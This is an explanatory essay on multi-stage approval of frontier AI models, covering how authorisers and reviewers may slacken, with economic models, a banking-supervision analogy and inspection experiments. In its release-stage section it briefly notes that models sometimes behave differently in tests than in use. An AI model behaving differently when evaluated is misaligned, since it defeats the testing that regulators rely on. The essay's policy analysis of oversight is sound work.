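# How multi-stage approval of AI systems divides responsibility between authorisers and reviewers

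## What a multi-stage approval is and how it can be divided

Multi-stage approval is a form of regulation in which a project needs permission at more than one point, or from more than one authority, before anyone may use or sell the result. Versions of it govern new medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations. Since about 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed it for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. It is a type of approval regulation. Carpenter (2024), a political scientist who studies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines approval regulation as regulation in which the regulator sets a minimum of experiments for a product and grants or withholds a licence based at least partly on their results.

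*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) uses Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft supplied the hardware on which OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT. Under Smith's hypothetical scheme, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre. OpenAI would need one licence to carry out a training run (the computation that produces a model) in that data centre and another to offer the finished model to customers. Suppose that one office decides on the training run and another decides on the release. Officials in the first office know that the second will examine the finished model and can reject it, so they might examine the training run less carefully.

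No US law sets up this exact arrangement, so American experience with it cannot answer the question. An executive order of June 2, 2026 disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, though the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to licensing in practice. A bill that would require permission both to develop and to deploy advanced models is still in committee, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

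The authoriser is the authority that examines an application first and can clear it to go on. The reviewer is the later authority that can refuse what the authoriser has cleared. OpenAI's training licence would be a provisional approval, which lets the applicant take the next step while leaving some safety questions for a later decision. The release licence would be the final approval, the last permission a system needs before use, sale or release. A veto is the power to stop an application that every earlier authority has approved. An authority makes a false approval when it clears a system it should have refused, and a false refusal when it blocks one it should have cleared.

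### Diligence and strictness

Diligence is the effort that an authority puts into finding faults. Strictness is how little risk it will accept once it knows about the risk. An authority can easily be strict without being diligent. For example, a licensing office could prohibit any model that helps a non-expert make a biological weapon, but check for this only by reading the developer's summary of the developer's own tests.

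*Certified Safe* (2024) recounts a drug disaster of 1937 in its case for licensing frontier AI. The manufacturer S.E. Massengill had a new liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat. Its control laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance and cleared the product, and the company shipped 633 crates. Nobody tested for toxicity until doctors reported deaths, when a laboratory of the American Medical Association found that the product contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, and stricter checks of flavour, appearance and fragrance would not have saved them.

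A later veto could make an authoriser less strict or less diligent. A reviewer can stop a system that the authoriser wrongly cleared, but an application that the authoriser wrongly refused never reaches the reviewer unless the applicant can appeal. The authoriser therefore has a good reason to relax its standard a little and pass doubtful cases on for review. This doesn't justify examining applications less carefully, because the authoriser has to notice a doubt before it can pass a case on as doubtful. Reduced diligence is also harder to see from outside, since an office can halve its testing without changing its rules, while a lower standard tends to show in published criteria and written reasons.

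### Three ways to divide an approval

When an approval is divided by time, officials judge the same project early and again late. *Certified Safe* describes a design of this kind, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. One regulator authorises the training run and, after experiments on the finished model, issues a card with the conditions of release. Officials may be tempted to postpone hard questions about a planned model on the grounds that the answers will be clearer in six months, which is often true. Meanwhile, the developer spends the money (over $100 million for the most capable models of 2024, according to the same work), and whoever finally has to answer must deal with a finished product and a company that has relied on the earlier permission.

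When an approval is divided by body, two authorities answer the same question. Smith discusses the US Departments of Commerce and Energy as alternative homes for a single licensing body. Suppose Congress instead told both departments to test whether each finished model could help with nuclear weapons. Energy might find any fault that Commerce might find, and it knows more about nuclear secrets. An extra week of testing at Commerce would then matter only if it found faults that Energy would miss. Authorities are most tempted to rely on each other under this kind of division. Commerce may rely on Energy's later or parallel tests, and Energy's staff may take a clearance from Commerce as a sign that there is little left to find.

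The departments could instead test for different things, with Commerce testing only for skill at breaking into computers and Energy only for nuclear secrets. Neither could then expect the other to catch its mistakes, which removes most of the temptation to slacken. The weak point is where their areas meet, because a model that can find flaws in a reactor's control software could fall to either department, and each may honestly believe that the other is testing for it.

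Real proposals mix these arrangements. In the Microsoft and OpenAI case, the data-centre licence would mostly concern the security of a site, while the training and release licences would concern the same model at two different times. Readers could infer little about the officials who license training from evidence that data-centre inspectors work hard.

### The points at which an authority can stop an AI project

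Smith divides the life of a frontier model into three stages: acquiring hardware, training and deployment. A regulator could also require permission at two other points, internal use and substantial later change. The information available to an authority differs a good deal across these five points.

At the hardware stage, an inspector can establish who owns the chips, how many there are, and how secure the site is against intruders and hackers. She has no model to judge yet, and she may not know whose model will run there, since many AI companies rent computing power from cloud providers.

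Before a training run starts, an authority can examine the developer's plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers might have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, with evidence on expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. Officials can check the security arrangements directly, but the expected capabilities are an uncertain forecast. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) report in *Frontier AI Regulation* that models' overall performance had tended to improve smoothly with more computation and data, while particular abilities sometimes appeared suddenly. Their examples are old and harmless (modular arithmetic, unscrambling words), and researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. Even so, officials can't infer from a good forecast of average performance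 which dangerous tasks a model will manage. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints during the run, which would give the authority better evidence than a forecast while training is still under way.

Once a model exists, its developer can use it internally, and an authority with access can test it directly. Anderljung and colleagues note that developers often deploy models on a small scale before wide release, with crowdworkers testing them and staff using them, and that a company might never release certain models and instead sell what they help it invent. A regime that requires permission only at release would cover none of this. Aviation offers a precedent for requiring permission earlier, since in the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights. Doing the same for AI is difficult partly because outsiders can't easily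 see what a company does with a model on its own computers. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, first among the obstacles to its scheme.

The authority has the most information at release, when it has a finished model, test results, the proposed safeguards and a plan for who gets access. But Anderljung and colleagues call exhaustive testing nearly impossible, given the range of tasks such a model might perform, and they note that models sometimes behave differently in tests and in use. Users also keep discovering problems after release. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A later refusal also can't undo some releases. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to researchers who applied for them, and within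 a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

If a system changes substantially after release, it may no longer be the one that was approved. Customers can train a model further on their own data. Developers can connect it to search engines and other software, which may extend its abilities while barely changing the model itself. By this point an authority can draw on records of real use and reports of harm, but it needs a rule for which changes require a new application. Carpenter gives the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one reason why approval regulation, if applied simplistically, may suit frontier AI badly.

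Knowledge generally grows across these points, while it becomes harder to stop a project without much loss. This gives a rough test of what a provisional approval can sensibly leave open. Questions about capabilities can often wait until there is a model to test, provided somebody tests it before staff start to use it. Security against theft has to be in place before there are any weights, because a thief could take them as soon as they exist. An authoriser may therefore reasonably spend little time on capability forecasts, but if they skip the security inspection because a reviewer will look at the model later, the reviewer cannot make up for the omission.

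### Moral hazard and diffusion of responsibility

Moral hazard is one of two mechanisms that could make an authoriser careless. It means taking less care because someone else will bear the consequences or catch any mistakes. The term comes from insurance, where a driver with full theft cover has less reason to lock the car. Moral hazard is a calculation, which invented figures can illustrate. Suppose one application in ten hides a serious fault that an extra week of work by the authoriser would find. Without a reviewer, that week prevents a disaster in one case in ten. With a reviewer who catches four out of five such faults, it prevents one in only one case in fifty. The week takes as much work as before, so an authoriser who weighs effort against benefit may well skip it.

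Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each party's sense of duty when several share a task. It can happen without deliberate calculation. An engineer who signs a safety certificate with five colleagues may feel that the certificate is the committee's responsibility rather than hers, even if she would be punished as severely as a sole signatory, and even if she has a low opinion of the other five.

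The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is moral hazard, the authoriser's effort should rise when it is penalised for each fault the reviewer finds, or when it learns that the reviewer is less reliable than it had assumed. If the cause is diffusion, making one named official responsible for the decision should help more. In a working agency the two probably occur together, and some measures, such as publishing the name of the official who cleared a failed system, would address both.

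To show either mechanism, a study has to compare the authoriser's effort on similar applications with and without a later veto. It could measure effort by hours spent, tests ordered, or the share of deliberately planted faults that the examiners find. If effort falls when a reviewer is present, the study can then vary the reviewer's reliability, the authoriser's own penalties, and the number of people who share the decision. The fall suggests moral hazard if it changes with the reliability and penalties, and diffusion if it grows with the number of people while the other two stay fixed. The study also has to rule out the innocent explanation that the authoriser has left a question to a reviewer better placed to answer it.

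Even if a fall in effort were proven, the public would not necessarily be worse off. One careful authority that catches 90 per cent of faults lets 10 per cent through. Two less careful authorities that each catch 70 per cent together let through only 9 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but 30 per cent if they both miss the same faults.

A regulator's refusal rate, which critics often cite when it is low, does not by itself show either mechanism. Two authorities could each refuse 2 applications in 100, even if one received 2 dangerous systems and caught both while the other received 20, caught 2 and cleared 18. Refusals may also be rare because applicants repair or withdraw weak applications before a formal decision, which seems likely wherever the regulator and the applicant design the tests together, as they do in aircraft certification. Deadlines can also lower the rate. The American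 drug law of 1938, for example, gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. A high refusal rate is also ambiguous, since a strict authority that examines little could produce one. Telling these cases apart requires a back-check, in which someone reopens a sample of the approvals and looks for what the examiners missed.

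## What theory predicts when a second authority can refuse

Suppose that an authoriser and a reviewer each miss 10 per cent of harmful applications and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that neither works less hard because the other exists. Together they clear only 1 per cent of harmful applications (10 per cent of 10 per cent). But they also refuse 19 per cent of sound applications, because only 81 per cent get past both authorities (90 per cent of 90 per cent).

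Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this trade-off in organisations generally in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They assume that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and ask how the arrangement of decision-makers changes the organisation's errors. In what they call a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, as in multi-stage approval. In a polyarchy, any one decision-maker can let the project go ahead, just as a book needs only one willing publisher. With the error rates above, a polyarchy of two would refuse only 1 per cent of sound applications but clear 19 per cent of harmful ones.

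Whether to add a reviewer depends on how common harmful applications are and how much damage each error does. If 20 of 1,000 applications are harmful, an authoriser alone would clear 2 of them and refuse 98 of the sound ones. Adding the reviewer prevents 1.8 false approvals on average and causes 88 more false refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a false approval does at least 49 times as much damage as a false refusal. That is easily true of a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but probably not of one that might write misleading advertisements.

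Other arrangements can reduce both errors at once. Sah and Stiglitz argued in *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) that enough fallible decision-makers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly as long as each does better than chance. For example, three authorities with the error rates above, deciding by majority vote, would get 2.8 per cent of cases wrong in each direction, and five would get 0.9 per cent wrong. The obstacle is the cost of employing more authorities, which Sah and Stiglitz weigh against the gains from more evaluation in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988). A regime that gives every authority a veto can't use majority voting, so each authority it adds lowers false approvals and raises false refusals.

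The 1 per cent figure also depends heavily on the two authorities' misses being independent. Suppose that a fifth of each authority's misses have a shared cause, such as a flaw in tests that the developer supplied to both. Of the 10 per cent that each misses, 2 points are then shared and 8 are independent. Together they miss 2 per cent plus 8 per cent of 8 per cent, or about 2.6 per cent. A third authority that read the same tests would lower this only to about 2.05 per cent, and no number of further readers could bring it below 2. Adding one authority that ran its own tests would reduce misses more than adding several that relied on the developer's.

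The example of 1,000 applications has so far assumed that each authority works equally hard whatever the other does. One in 50 of the applications that reach the authoriser is harmful. The authoriser passes on 884, of which 2 are harmful, so the reviewer sees only one harmful application in 442. A reviewer who knows this has less reason to look hard, so both authorities can be tempted to relax.

### When each authority chooses its own effort

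A small model can show how far these temptations go. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no published study stands behind it.

A harmful application arrives with probability p. The authoriser detects it with probability e, which also measures the authoriser's effort. This effort costs ce²/2, so each further improvement in detection costs more than the one before. The reviewer detects it with probability r at a cost of cr²/2. If both miss it, each loses L, which represents public blame, budget cuts and the officials' own feelings about the harm.

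An authority working alone expects to lose pL(1 − e) from missed faults and ce²/2 from effort. Raising e reduces the first loss at rate pL and increases the second at rate ce, so the authority increases its effort until e = pL/c. This ratio, k, is the share of harmful applications that a lone authority would catch. It is assumed to be below 1, because no authority can catch more than all of them.

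When a reviewer is added, extra detection by the authoriser matters only in cases that the reviewer would have missed, so its benefit shrinks from pL to pL(1 − r), and the authoriser chooses e = k(1 − r). By the same reasoning, the reviewer chooses r = k(1 − e). If neither can see how hard the other works, both equations hold only when each chooses k/(1 + k).

At k = 0.8, a lone authority catches 80 per cent of harmful applications and misses 20 per cent. Two authorities each catch 44 per cent and together miss 31 per cent, so adding the second makes the public less safe. At k = 0.5, adding a second authority makes the public safer, because a lone authority misses 50 per cent, while two authorities each catch a third and together miss 44 per cent. Adding a reviewer therefore does harm when k is above about 0.62, where the authoriser would have been careful alone, and helps when k is below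 that, where the authoriser would have been careless anyway.

The result is different if the reviewer can see how much effort the authoriser made before choosing its own, for example by reading the authoriser's test records. The reviewer then makes up part of any shortfall, and the authoriser knows this. At k = 0.8 the authoriser does nothing and the reviewer catches 80 per cent, leaving a miss rate of 20 per cent, as if the authoriser did not exist. The same happens at every value of k from 0.5 upwards. Statistics on harmful releases would not show the problem, because the system performs as well as a single diligent authority. The developer would notice it, though, because every refusal would come at the last stage, after it had spent the money.

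One possible remedy is to penalise the authoriser by L for each harmful application that the reviewer catches. The authoriser then loses L whenever it clears something harmful, whether or not the reviewer steps in, so it has the same incentive as a lone authority. At k = 0.8, its effort returns to 0.8. The reviewer has less left to find and lowers its own effort to 0.16, but the miss rate still falls to 16.8 per cent. The remedy works whether or not the reviewer can see the authoriser's effort.

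| Arrangement | Authoriser catches (k = 0.8) | Reviewer catches (k = 0.8) | Both miss (k = 0.8) | Both miss (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoriser alone | 80% | none | 20% | 50% |
| Two authorities, effort hidden | 44% | 44% | 31% | 44% |
| Two authorities, reviewer sees authoriser's effort | 0% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Two authorities, authoriser charged for reviewer's catches | 80% | 16% | 16.8% | 37.5% |

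### Which assumptions matter

The fall in effort depends on two assumptions. The first is that both authorities look for the same faults, so if one catches a fault, the other's work on it is unnecessary. If they looked for different faults, each would choose k in its own area. The second is that an authority suffers only when harm occurs. The repair works because it removes this assumption for the authoriser.

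The model also assumes that each authority correctly judges how hard the other works. If each wrongly believed that the other was as diligent as a lone authority, then at k = 0.8 each would choose an effort of 0.16, and together they would miss 71 per cent of harmful applications, which is much worse than any result in the table. Two authorities acting in good faith could make this mistake if they never told each other what they had tested.

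Some of the simplifications make the pair look better than it would be. The model treats the two authorities' misses as independent, although officials who read the same documents will tend to miss the same things. The cost formula also treats the first bit of effort as almost no burden, which is why a third authority, again with hidden effort, would slightly improve the result at k = 0.8, from 31 to 28 per cent. In practice, officials have to read the file before they can find anything, and that minimum effort might lead some authorities to stop reading altogether. A different cost formula would move the crossover at 0.62 but would not remove the temptation to rely on the other authority.

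The model makes four other simplifications. The authorities never refuse sound applications, so the model can't show whether more effort by one of them also causes more false refusals. The reviewer spends effort even on applications that the authoriser has refused, which makes little difference when harmful applications are rare. Developers submit the same applications whatever the authorities do. The officials act only on calculation, so the model covers moral hazard but not diffusion of responsibility, which could lower their effort further.

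The two authorities also spend less on effort than a lone authority, but this saving would rarely justify their higher miss rate, at least where a lone authority would have been careful. At k = 0.8 the pair spends about 0.20c, against 0.32c for a lone authority. The saving would outweigh the additional harm if the public lost exactly L, but not if it lost more than about 1.4 times L. For most dangerous technologies the public's loss is surely much larger than that, since an agency can lose only its reputation, its budget and its staff's careers, while a disaster may kill thousands of people.

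### Shared blame

In the model, each authority bears the full L when harm occurs. In practice, an inquiry often divides the blame. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström showed why this weakens effort in groups whose members work for a shared result and may be tempted to free-ride on one another. Lecture notes with the same title (Border 2004) give a full proof for the case where outsiders can observe the team's output but not anyone's individual effort. The theorem is that no rule that divides exactly the whole output among the members can make all of them work as hard as would be best for the team.

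The proof is easiest to follow with two people. When both work as hard as is best for the team, each person's last hour of work costs them about as much as it adds to output, say £100. If one of them skips that hour, output falls by about £100. To deter this, that person's pay must fall by at least £100. Nobody knows who skipped the hour, so both people's pay must fall by that much, or £200 in total. But there is only £100 less output to share, so the two losses can't add up to £200, and at least one person therefore gains by skipping the hour. With ten people, pay would have to fall by £1,000 in total, while output would still fall by only about £100.

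Holmstrom's remedy is to drop the requirement that the members' pay add up to the output. Border gives an example in which each member receives a bonus that more than compensates them for their effort if output reaches the ideal level, and nothing if it falls short. If one member is idle, everyone loses the whole bonus. Somebody outside the team has to keep the money the members lose, and Holmstrom sees this as a new role for the principal, the party for whom the team works.

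When a harmful system gets past both an authoriser and a reviewer, there is often no way to tell whose effort fell short. Suppose the inquiry splits the blame evenly, so that each authority loses L/2. In the example with k = 0.8, this halves k to 0.4 and raises the miss rate with hidden effort from 31 to 51 per cent. A legislature that wants both authorities to take care should therefore hold each fully responsible, even though the combined penalties then exceed one authority's share of the fault.

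Holmstrom's remedy is harder to apply to real officials. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that it does not generally produce the best level of effort if team members dislike risk. A careful official may still lose everything because of a colleague's mistake, and officials who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept that possibility. Rasmusen's alternative is a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is bad. It works in a wider range of cases than any other contract that keeps the team's pay equal to its output, but a civil service seems very unlikely to adopt it.

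Better measurement may be more practical. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, finds that a team can reach efficient effort without Holmstrom's outside party if outsiders measure enough separate results. The number of results must exceed the total number of kinds of effort divided by one less than the number of members. Two authorities with one kind of effort each would therefore need at least three results. A regime that records only whether harm occurred measures one result. It could get closer to three by also recording the faults the authoriser finds and those it misses but the reviewer finds, provided these records carry separate information about each authority's work.

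### The effect of being overruled

In the models so far, an authority works less hard because another may do its work for it. It might also work less hard because another may use its work to reach a decision it dislikes. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) analyses this problem in bank supervision and compares its results with Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 model of a superior and a subordinate.

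Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority will often accept a subordinate's proposal because the subordinate knows more and their aims are close enough. The subordinate then has real authority, and a reason to investigate and develop good proposals. But if the superior investigates too, she will sometimes know enough to impose her own choice, and the subordinate will see their own work as wasted. The more likely this is, the less initiative the subordinate shows, so a superior who is too busy to investigate discourages initiative less. A reviewer with few staff might therefore get more initiative from an authoriser than a well-staffed reviewer would, although it would also catch fewer problems itself.

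Carletti and colleagues change this analysis by adding the regulated firms, which respond to both supervisors. They model arrangements such as the euro area's, in which the European Central Bank has authority over banks but relies on national supervisors for much of the inspection. The model starts with a local supervisor acting alone.

Each bank chooses how risky its investments will be. Its owners keep the profits if the investments succeed, and deposit insurance covers much of the loss if they fail, so a bank with little capital of its own tends to take too much risk. The local supervisor decides how hard to inspect, and the harder it inspects, the more likely it is to see a bank's true position. If it finds too much risk, it can try to take over the bank. If the takeover goes ahead, the owners lose everything and the supervisor chooses safer investments. But a takeover also has drawbacks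 for the supervisor, such as possible damage to its reputation or the loss of a national champion.

In the model, banks fall into three groups by how much capital they have. Those with plenty choose investments that already meet the supervisor's standard. Those with somewhat less make their investments just safe enough to avoid a takeover. The weakest find this too expensive, so they keep their risky investments and hope the supervisor won't catch them. More of these weak banks comply when the supervisor inspects more, and inspecting is more worthwhile when fewer banks comply. In equilibrium, neither the supervisor nor any bank would gain by changing what it does.

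A central supervisor then takes over the decision to intervene. The local supervisor still does all the inspecting and reports its findings truthfully. The central supervisor is tougher, either because intervening costs it less or because it gives more weight to the damage from a bank failure. This has two opposite effects on the local supervisor's effort.

The central supervisor's power to take over banks can discourage local supervisors from inspecting them. Some banks are risky enough that the central supervisor would take them over, but not risky enough that the local supervisor would want it to. Inspecting such a bank leads to a takeover that the local supervisor would rather avoid. In a draft of the same paper, Carletti and colleagues (2016) write that local agents will therefore sometimes "prefer to remain ignorant", which means they avoid collecting information rather than concealing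 it.

The other effect encourages inspection. A tougher standard costs the banks more to meet, so fewer of them comply. Some of those that stop complying are also too risky in the local supervisor's view, so it has more reason to inspect. If the two supervisors nearly agree, this effect outweighs the discouraging one, and the local supervisor works harder than it did when it was independent. If they disagree widely, the discouraging effect is larger. The journal version of *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* keeps both findings, with banks holding riskier portfolios when the disagreement is large and taking less risk when it is small.

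In the working paper's numerical example of wide disagreement, a takeover costs the local supervisor 0.25 of the bank's total funds and the central one about 0.126. When the local supervisor is independent, its inspection has a 4.1 per cent chance of revealing a bank's position, and about 9 per cent of banks ignore its standard. When the central supervisor is in charge, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent, and about 35 per cent of banks ignore the tougher standard. The average probability that a bank's investments succeed, counting the effect of takeovers, falls from 67.2 to 66.8 per cent. It would be 66.7 per cent with no supervision, so central control removes most of the benefit of supervision.

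Under the same equations, if a takeover cost the central supervisor 0.24, very close to the local figure, the chance of detection would rise to about 4.4 per cent. Inspection stays above its original level until the central cost falls to about 0.14, a little over half of the local cost. In this example, the two supervisors have to disagree quite strongly before centralisation reduces effort. Below that point inspection falls steeply, and for costs only slightly below 0.14 the equations also allow an outcome in which the local supervisor does not inspect at all and no bank changes its behaviour.

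Carletti and colleagues find that if the local supervisor stops inspecting altogether, the central supervisor does better to give the whole decision back, because a lenient supervisor who inspects is more useful than a strict one who has no information. If local effort has fallen but not disappeared, the central supervisor still prefers to keep control, because it can apply its tougher standard to the banks that the local supervisor does catch.

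It also matters why the supervisors disagree. Two supervisors who differ only in what a takeover costs them will want the same investments for a bank they have taken over. But a central supervisor that fears bank failure more will also impose safer investments than the local supervisor would choose. In slides on the paper, Carletti and colleagues call the local supervisor "unhappy no matter what happens", since it dislikes the outcome even at banks it wanted to take over. In their example of this case, detection falls less, from 3.7 to 3.1 per cent, but the example's other numbers also differ, so it does not show that the problem is milder.

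The comparison with AI approval is closest when a reviewer relies on evidence that the authoriser gathers. Suppose the authoriser tests models and the reviewer can refuse to release them. If the authoriser thinks some knowledge of virology is acceptable, but expects the reviewer to refuse any model that has it, the authoriser has a reason to leave virology out of its tests. A penalty for each harmful model it clears would not fully solve this, because the authoriser does not regard these models as harmful. The two would do better to agree on a standard beforehand, or the reviewer could specify which tests the authoriser must run.

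The encouraging effect may be weaker in AI because it depends on banks responding to a tougher standard by breaking it and hoping not to be caught. A developer who needs a licence for every model might instead fix the model or delay applying. A tougher reviewer would then give the authoriser no additional rule-breakers to find, but the discouraging effect would remain. The banking model fits better if developers can hide dangerous abilities or run models internally without permission. Its predictions still need to be checked against how bank supervisors have actually behaved.

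Carletti and colleagues describe several features of real regimes that could limit the problem. The European Central Bank can take any bank in the euro area under its direct supervision, which in their model would act as a threat and increase the local supervisor's reward for effort. It also has its own staff lead inspection teams and mixes nationalities within them. In the United States, federal and local teams inspect state-chartered banks in alternate years. All of these arrangements give the central body some information independent of the local supervisor, who therefore can't prevent a takeover merely by failing to look.

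### Why a second authority might increase effort

The models above mostly leave out the embarrassment of being publicly reversed. If an authoriser clears an AI system and the reviewer then refuses it for a fault the authoriser should have found, the authoriser may suffer more than if nobody had checked again. Without a reviewer, the fault might have stayed hidden for years, until the responsible official had moved to another job. A reviewer brings faults to light sooner and makes them easier to trace to a particular decision.

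To include this in the worked example, let m be the authoriser's loss from a reversal as a fraction of its loss when harm occurs. The authoriser now chooses e = k(1 − r + mr). With m = 0 this is the original model, and with m = 1 it is the repair described earlier. If m is above 1, the authoriser loses more from a reversal than from harm, so it works harder than it would alone. At k = 0.8 with hidden effort, two authorities perform as well as a lone one once m reaches about 0.69. The loss from a reversal therefore doesn't have to match the loss from harm, but it has to be fairly large, and a memorandum from the reviewer alone probably won't change officials' habits.

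The effect also depends on what sort of reversal officials fear. If the reviewer refuses a model by applying a stricter standard, the authoriser has made no mistake and could not have avoided the reversal by working harder. An authoriser embarrassed by such reversals might start guessing the reviewer's preferences instead of looking for faults. It might also refuse every doubtful application, which would keep its reversal rate low but increase false refusals. Publishing the reason for each reversal would help, since readers could then tell a missed fault from a difference of opinion.

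A second authority can also increase effort when each authority's work makes the other's more useful. Suppose that the authoriser can easily spot suspicious results but can't confirm them, and that the reviewer can run a laborious test but needs to know where to aim it. The authoriser's careful notes could help a diligent reviewer find a serious fault, but would be useless to a lazy one. Each authority then has more reason to work when the other works, which is the opposite of what happens in the worked example. But if one authority is lax, the other's effort can become pointless too.

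In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), the American patent scholar Mark Lemley made a case for accepting low effort at the first stage. Critics had complained that US patent examiners spend too little time on each application and so grant many bad patents. Lemley replied that few patents ever matter commercially, and that courts can examine the validity of those few in detail if someone sues over them. In his view, this costs society much less than examining every application thoroughly.

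Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 applications arrive and only 20 matter. If the authoriser examines every application for 100 hours, the total is 100,000 hours. If it spends 10 hours on each, and review adds 500 hours for each of the 20 that matter, the total is 20,000 hours, and each important case gets 510 hours instead of 100. The authoriser's own hours would fall by 90 per cent, but that would be a sensible use of public money and no evidence of moral hazard. A critic who measured only those hours might see a loss of diligence and blame the courts.

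Lemley's argument relies on three features of patents. First, the damage a bad patent does before a court examines it, such as when a small company pays for a licence rather than fight, is mostly financial, and a court can stop it later. Second, competitors have a reason to identify the patents that matter, because they would have to pay. Third, and above all, most applications never matter. If a licensing office received only 20 applications a year, all for models capable of serious harm, every one would need the 500-hour examination, and a 10-hour first look would only add 200 hours of work.

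## Experiments on people who check one after another

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. In early experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. The term covers this fall in effort whatever its cause, including moral hazard and diffusion of responsibility.

An authoriser and a reviewer check one after the other, whereas people in rope-pulling experiments all pull at once. The first checker may make less effort because they know someone will check again. The second may know what the first found and trust it. Experiments have more often found reduced effort in the second checker, but only reduced effort in the first would show that a later veto makes an authoriser careless.

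### When the second checker can see the first one's verdict

Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey tested both positions in two laboratory experiments, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied* in 2022. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes them. Participants handled three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including checking the quality of the chemicals. Some did this check alone, and others did it as the first or second member of a team of two. The second member received the first one's verdicts in only one of the experiments.

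Neither checker slackened when the second could not see the first's verdicts, although Cymek and Manzey had expected both to. When second checkers could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, they checked substantially less and didn't put the effort they saved into their other work. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, add that these second checkers checked less often as the session went on, and so missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone. The first checkers did not slacken in this experiment either. Teams found more defects than individuals in both experiments, so the second check still improved safety.

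Cymek's 2024 experiments used a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Participants had to search grainy images for the letter E and ignore the letter F. The images stayed blurred except in a small rectangle around the mouse pointer, so the program could record how much of each image people examined and for how long. Only 36 Es appeared in 320 images. The analysis covered 60 people in the experiment that withheld the first inspector's results and 57 in the experiment that passed them on.

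The teamwork was faked, with no connection between the computers. Second inspectors saw marks produced by a script, which marked every E in the first 240 images and none of the nine in the last 80, to imitate a reliable colleague who gets tired or distracted. The table gives the averages.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results withheld: share of each image examined | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
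| Results withheld: Es found, out of 9 in each block of 80 images | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Marks passed on: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks passed on: Es found, out of 9 in the last block | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Marks passed on: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

In the experiment without shared results, the differences between lone, first and second inspectors were small enough to be due to chance. A pair found 71 per cent of the Es, and a lone inspector found 40 per cent. Two lone inspectors whose misses were independent would together have found about 64 per cent, so working as a team did not reduce the share they found.

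When second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors did. This is weak evidence of loafing, because they did not spend significantly less time than people working alone. Part of the gap arose because first inspectors took longer than lone inspectors, though this difference just missed statistical significance. Cymek suggests that knowing a colleague would see their marks may have made first inspectors try harder. If so, the effect would be a mild version of the fear of being publicly reversed.

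Cymek recruited only enough people to detect large differences between the groups, so a moderate fall in effort could have gone unnoticed. This matters less for the first inspectors, who if anything examined more of each image and found more Es than people working alone. In both experiments, the pairs raised more false alarms than lone inspectors, as Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic predicts when either checker can object alone.

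Older studies that Cymek describes fit the same pattern. Bertović (2016) had people search ultrasonic images of a copper component for cracks and pores. First inspectors who expected a second inspection did as well as people working alone. Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people check a document for errors. People spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable checker, but not when they followed a less reliable one. This dependence on the other checker's reliability looks more like moral hazard than diffusion of responsibility.

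Second checkers slackened much more in the chemical plant than in the letter search. Cymek tentatively attributes this to workload, since people in the plant had other tasks to do, but the studies also differed in other ways. If workload is the reason, a reviewer with a long queue of applications will rely on the authoriser's work more than a reviewer with time to spare.

People who check at the same time can both slacken. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had people monitor an automated system, either alone or with someone else. Those who shared the job and expected no individual feedback found 25 per cent fewer failures than those working alone, and even their combined result was no better than one person's. When they expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people alone and the team did better. The experiment is more like two agencies testing the same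 model in the same month than an authoriser followed by a reviewer, but individual feedback is simple enough to try in either case.

### Attention that falls without anyone noticing

The circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues measured how much people trust a machine that has checked before them. The 42 students in the analysis searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, again through a small movable window. Some worked alone. Others received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects. Panda only moved over the boards, and the experimenters had scripted the marks. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images but missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80 images.

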